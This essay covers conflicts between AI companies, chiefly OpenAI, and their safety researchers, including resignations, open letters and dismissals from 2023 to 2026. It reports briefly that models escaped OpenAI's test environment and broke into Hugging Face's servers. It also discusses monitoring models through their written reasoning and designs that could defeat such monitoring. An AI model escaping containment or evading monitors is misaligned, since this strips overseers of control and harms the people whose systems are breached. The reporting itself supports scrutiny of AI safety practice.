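In 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

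OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model and that they would accept delays to releases. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and spread its work across the company.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that eight safety-minded people had recently left the company. Not all of them left in protest, since OpenAI had reportedly fired two for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He also said he had given up his shares so that he could criticize the company.

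He had to make that choice because of OpenAI's exit agreements. The Decoder, citing Vox, reported that former employees who broke the confidentiality terms could lose shares worth millions. OpenAI did not deny the clauses existed but said it had never enforced them. After the press reported on them, it released most former staff from the ban on criticism.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024), they asked companies to be more open about the possible harms of their models and to stop using broad confidentiality agreements to silence people. The signers argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that the companies' own governance would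 not be enough. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record.

OpenAI did change its governance that year, setting up a Safety and Security Committee in May and making it an independent board committee in September, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. A month later it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, wrote that neither was ready. But he said he had accomplished what he set out to do at OpenAI and could have more effect outside it, so his departure was only partly a protest.

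The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, was also unstable. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that his successor later left to become an intern on a healthcare team, and that OpenAI had divided the team's work among several groups. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company disbanded the team in the summer of 2026.

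When Microsoft closed one of its ethics teams in 2023, it gave the same defense, that the staff had moved into product teams. This can be a good idea, since several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wished that product teams had consulted them earlier. But specialists who move into a product team take orders from the manager whose launch they might need to delay. They also lose a leader who can demand computing power for them, as Leike tried to do. Reorganization is therefore weak evidence that a company has abandoned safety, but it makes it hard for anyone to build influence.

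Resignations can also move safety research to another company. A group that included several safety researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined it in 2024. Anthropic's founding gave safety researchers another possible employer, but it also added a competitor to the AI race that many of them worried about.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures in one early version. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of such research.

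The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers wanted the ability to slow down later if necessary. He thinks this let so many people sign because they did not need to agree on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Some newspapers, however, reported the letter as a call to slow down at once.

The statement had some support from management. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment. The companies had little to lose by agreeing, because the signers addressed their request to the government and said that competition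 kept any one company from slowing down alone. A company would have had much more to lose by agreeing to an employee's request to delay its next model.

The letter did not require any company to change its practices, and other events make its influence hard to judge. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that models had escaped its test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development, and Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. The break-in probably influenced these statements more than the letter did, though the letter had shown the executives that their staff would support them.

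### The September testimonies

Some researchers also spoke out individually. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%, as TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reports.

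In the same month, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies and publicizes the risk of losing control of AI, collected testimonies in which AI researchers warned that companies were rushing to build systems that improve themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as putting the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calling it "ridiculously high".

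One claim in the testimonies was that laboratories celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. This is plausible, since Baum had argued that scientists honour intellectual merit above benefit to society, and Ali and colleagues found that companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving metrics. It is also easier to celebrate a new model, which colleagues can see and use, than an accident that someone prevented. But Palisade did not draw a random sample, and people who believe that their employer is being reckless may be more likely to notice when new models are celebrated. Records of pay, promotions and computing power would be better evidence. OpenAI's failure to give Leike's team all the computing power it needed supports the claim more strongly than general impressions do.

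Concern extended beyond safety researchers. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes a statement on AI risk by Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher who works on capabilities. Kokotajlo told the senators that he had resigned partly to speak more freely. Hubinger and Nanda show that some employees can now speak quite freely without resigning, at least about the size of the danger, though neither disclosed how their employer's models worked.

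### The October dismissals

OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact with METR, a non-profit that the company had asked to examine the incident.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to this person to disappear. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

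The three reported different explanations. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he objected that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Wang's case was about an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her access to it for recruiting and had not removed the access when she asked.

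OpenAI responded that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the three had described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because they keep employment matters private.

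The published evidence is not enough to determine who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI had let Korbak work closely with METR, which a company determined to keep outsiders away would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI also made a serious public accusation without producing the evidence for it. Google's dismissal of Mitchell was similarly hard to judge, because a company can use confidentiality rules to punish a real leak or to get rid of a critic, and outsiders see the same announcement in both cases.

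The dispute was especially hard to avoid because the safety concern and the trade secret overlapped. Current reasoning models write out their working in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another program can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The three had warned that new designs could make models more capable but harder to monitor in this way. A researcher may have to describe the design to explain this concern fully to an outside expert, and the design is what a competitor would most like to know. Anthropic faced the same problem when it agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, and it told its own staff not to share model architectures with them.

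In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers speak openly with other safety organizations. They feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it agreed about monitoring and was finalizing contracts with assessors. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

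It is unclear whether the protest changed any safety practice. OpenAI said in October that it had run a pilot in which researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, Hindustan Times reports. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, so the company controlled part of what the researchers could tell the public.

### Suppressed or heard?

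On one reading, the culture of these companies discourages researchers from raising concerns. The evidence includes the exit agreements, the anonymous signatures of 2024 and the phone inspections of 2026. The most direct harm is to researchers who have not yet acted on their concerns. If Korbak's colleagues believe he lost his job for talking to METR, they may avoid METR even if OpenAI had a good reason to fire him.

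Another interpretation is that AI companies employ and listen to more safety researchers than universities ever did. OpenAI has employed many people to work on AGI safety since its founding, according to Fortune (2024). When Hobbhahn talked to academics in Tübingen in 2022, they worried that nobody would publish such work. OpenAI promised Leike's team a fifth of its computing power, which no university could have done, so an academic might have envied his position even when he complained. Company staff can also study the newest models before release, and some have the attention of chief executives who publicly say the danger is real.

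The comparison with universities is plausible but hard to check, because job titles change with every reorganization and Silva's counts of conference papers leave out much of what companies do. The comparison also doesn't account for differences in independence. Tenured professors can criticize a company's models without losing their salaries, but they usually can't see how the models work, while employees can see much more but are less free to talk about it.

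The two readings are compatible, because a company can fund safety research and still overrule or dismiss the people who do it. What employees obtained depended largely on how much their employer had to give up. Google gave up one military contract, and OpenAI stopped enforcing clauses that had become embarrassing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported a request to the government that would also bind their competitors. Companies were much more resistant to requests for computing power, delayed launches or control over confidential designs, which matches what Widder and colleagues found among ordinary engineers. This pattern doesn't require executives to have contempt for ethics, although executives who cared more about safety could have chosen to give up more for it.

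The people in these episodes are not a random sample of AI researchers. Someone with savings, a famous name or another job offer can speak out at less risk, and journalists are more interested in a resignation than in a problem that a manager quietly fixed. Critics may also have differed from their colleagues from the start. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. The publication Transformer reported that Leike, Kokotajlo and two others who later left or lost their jobs had apparently not signed it.
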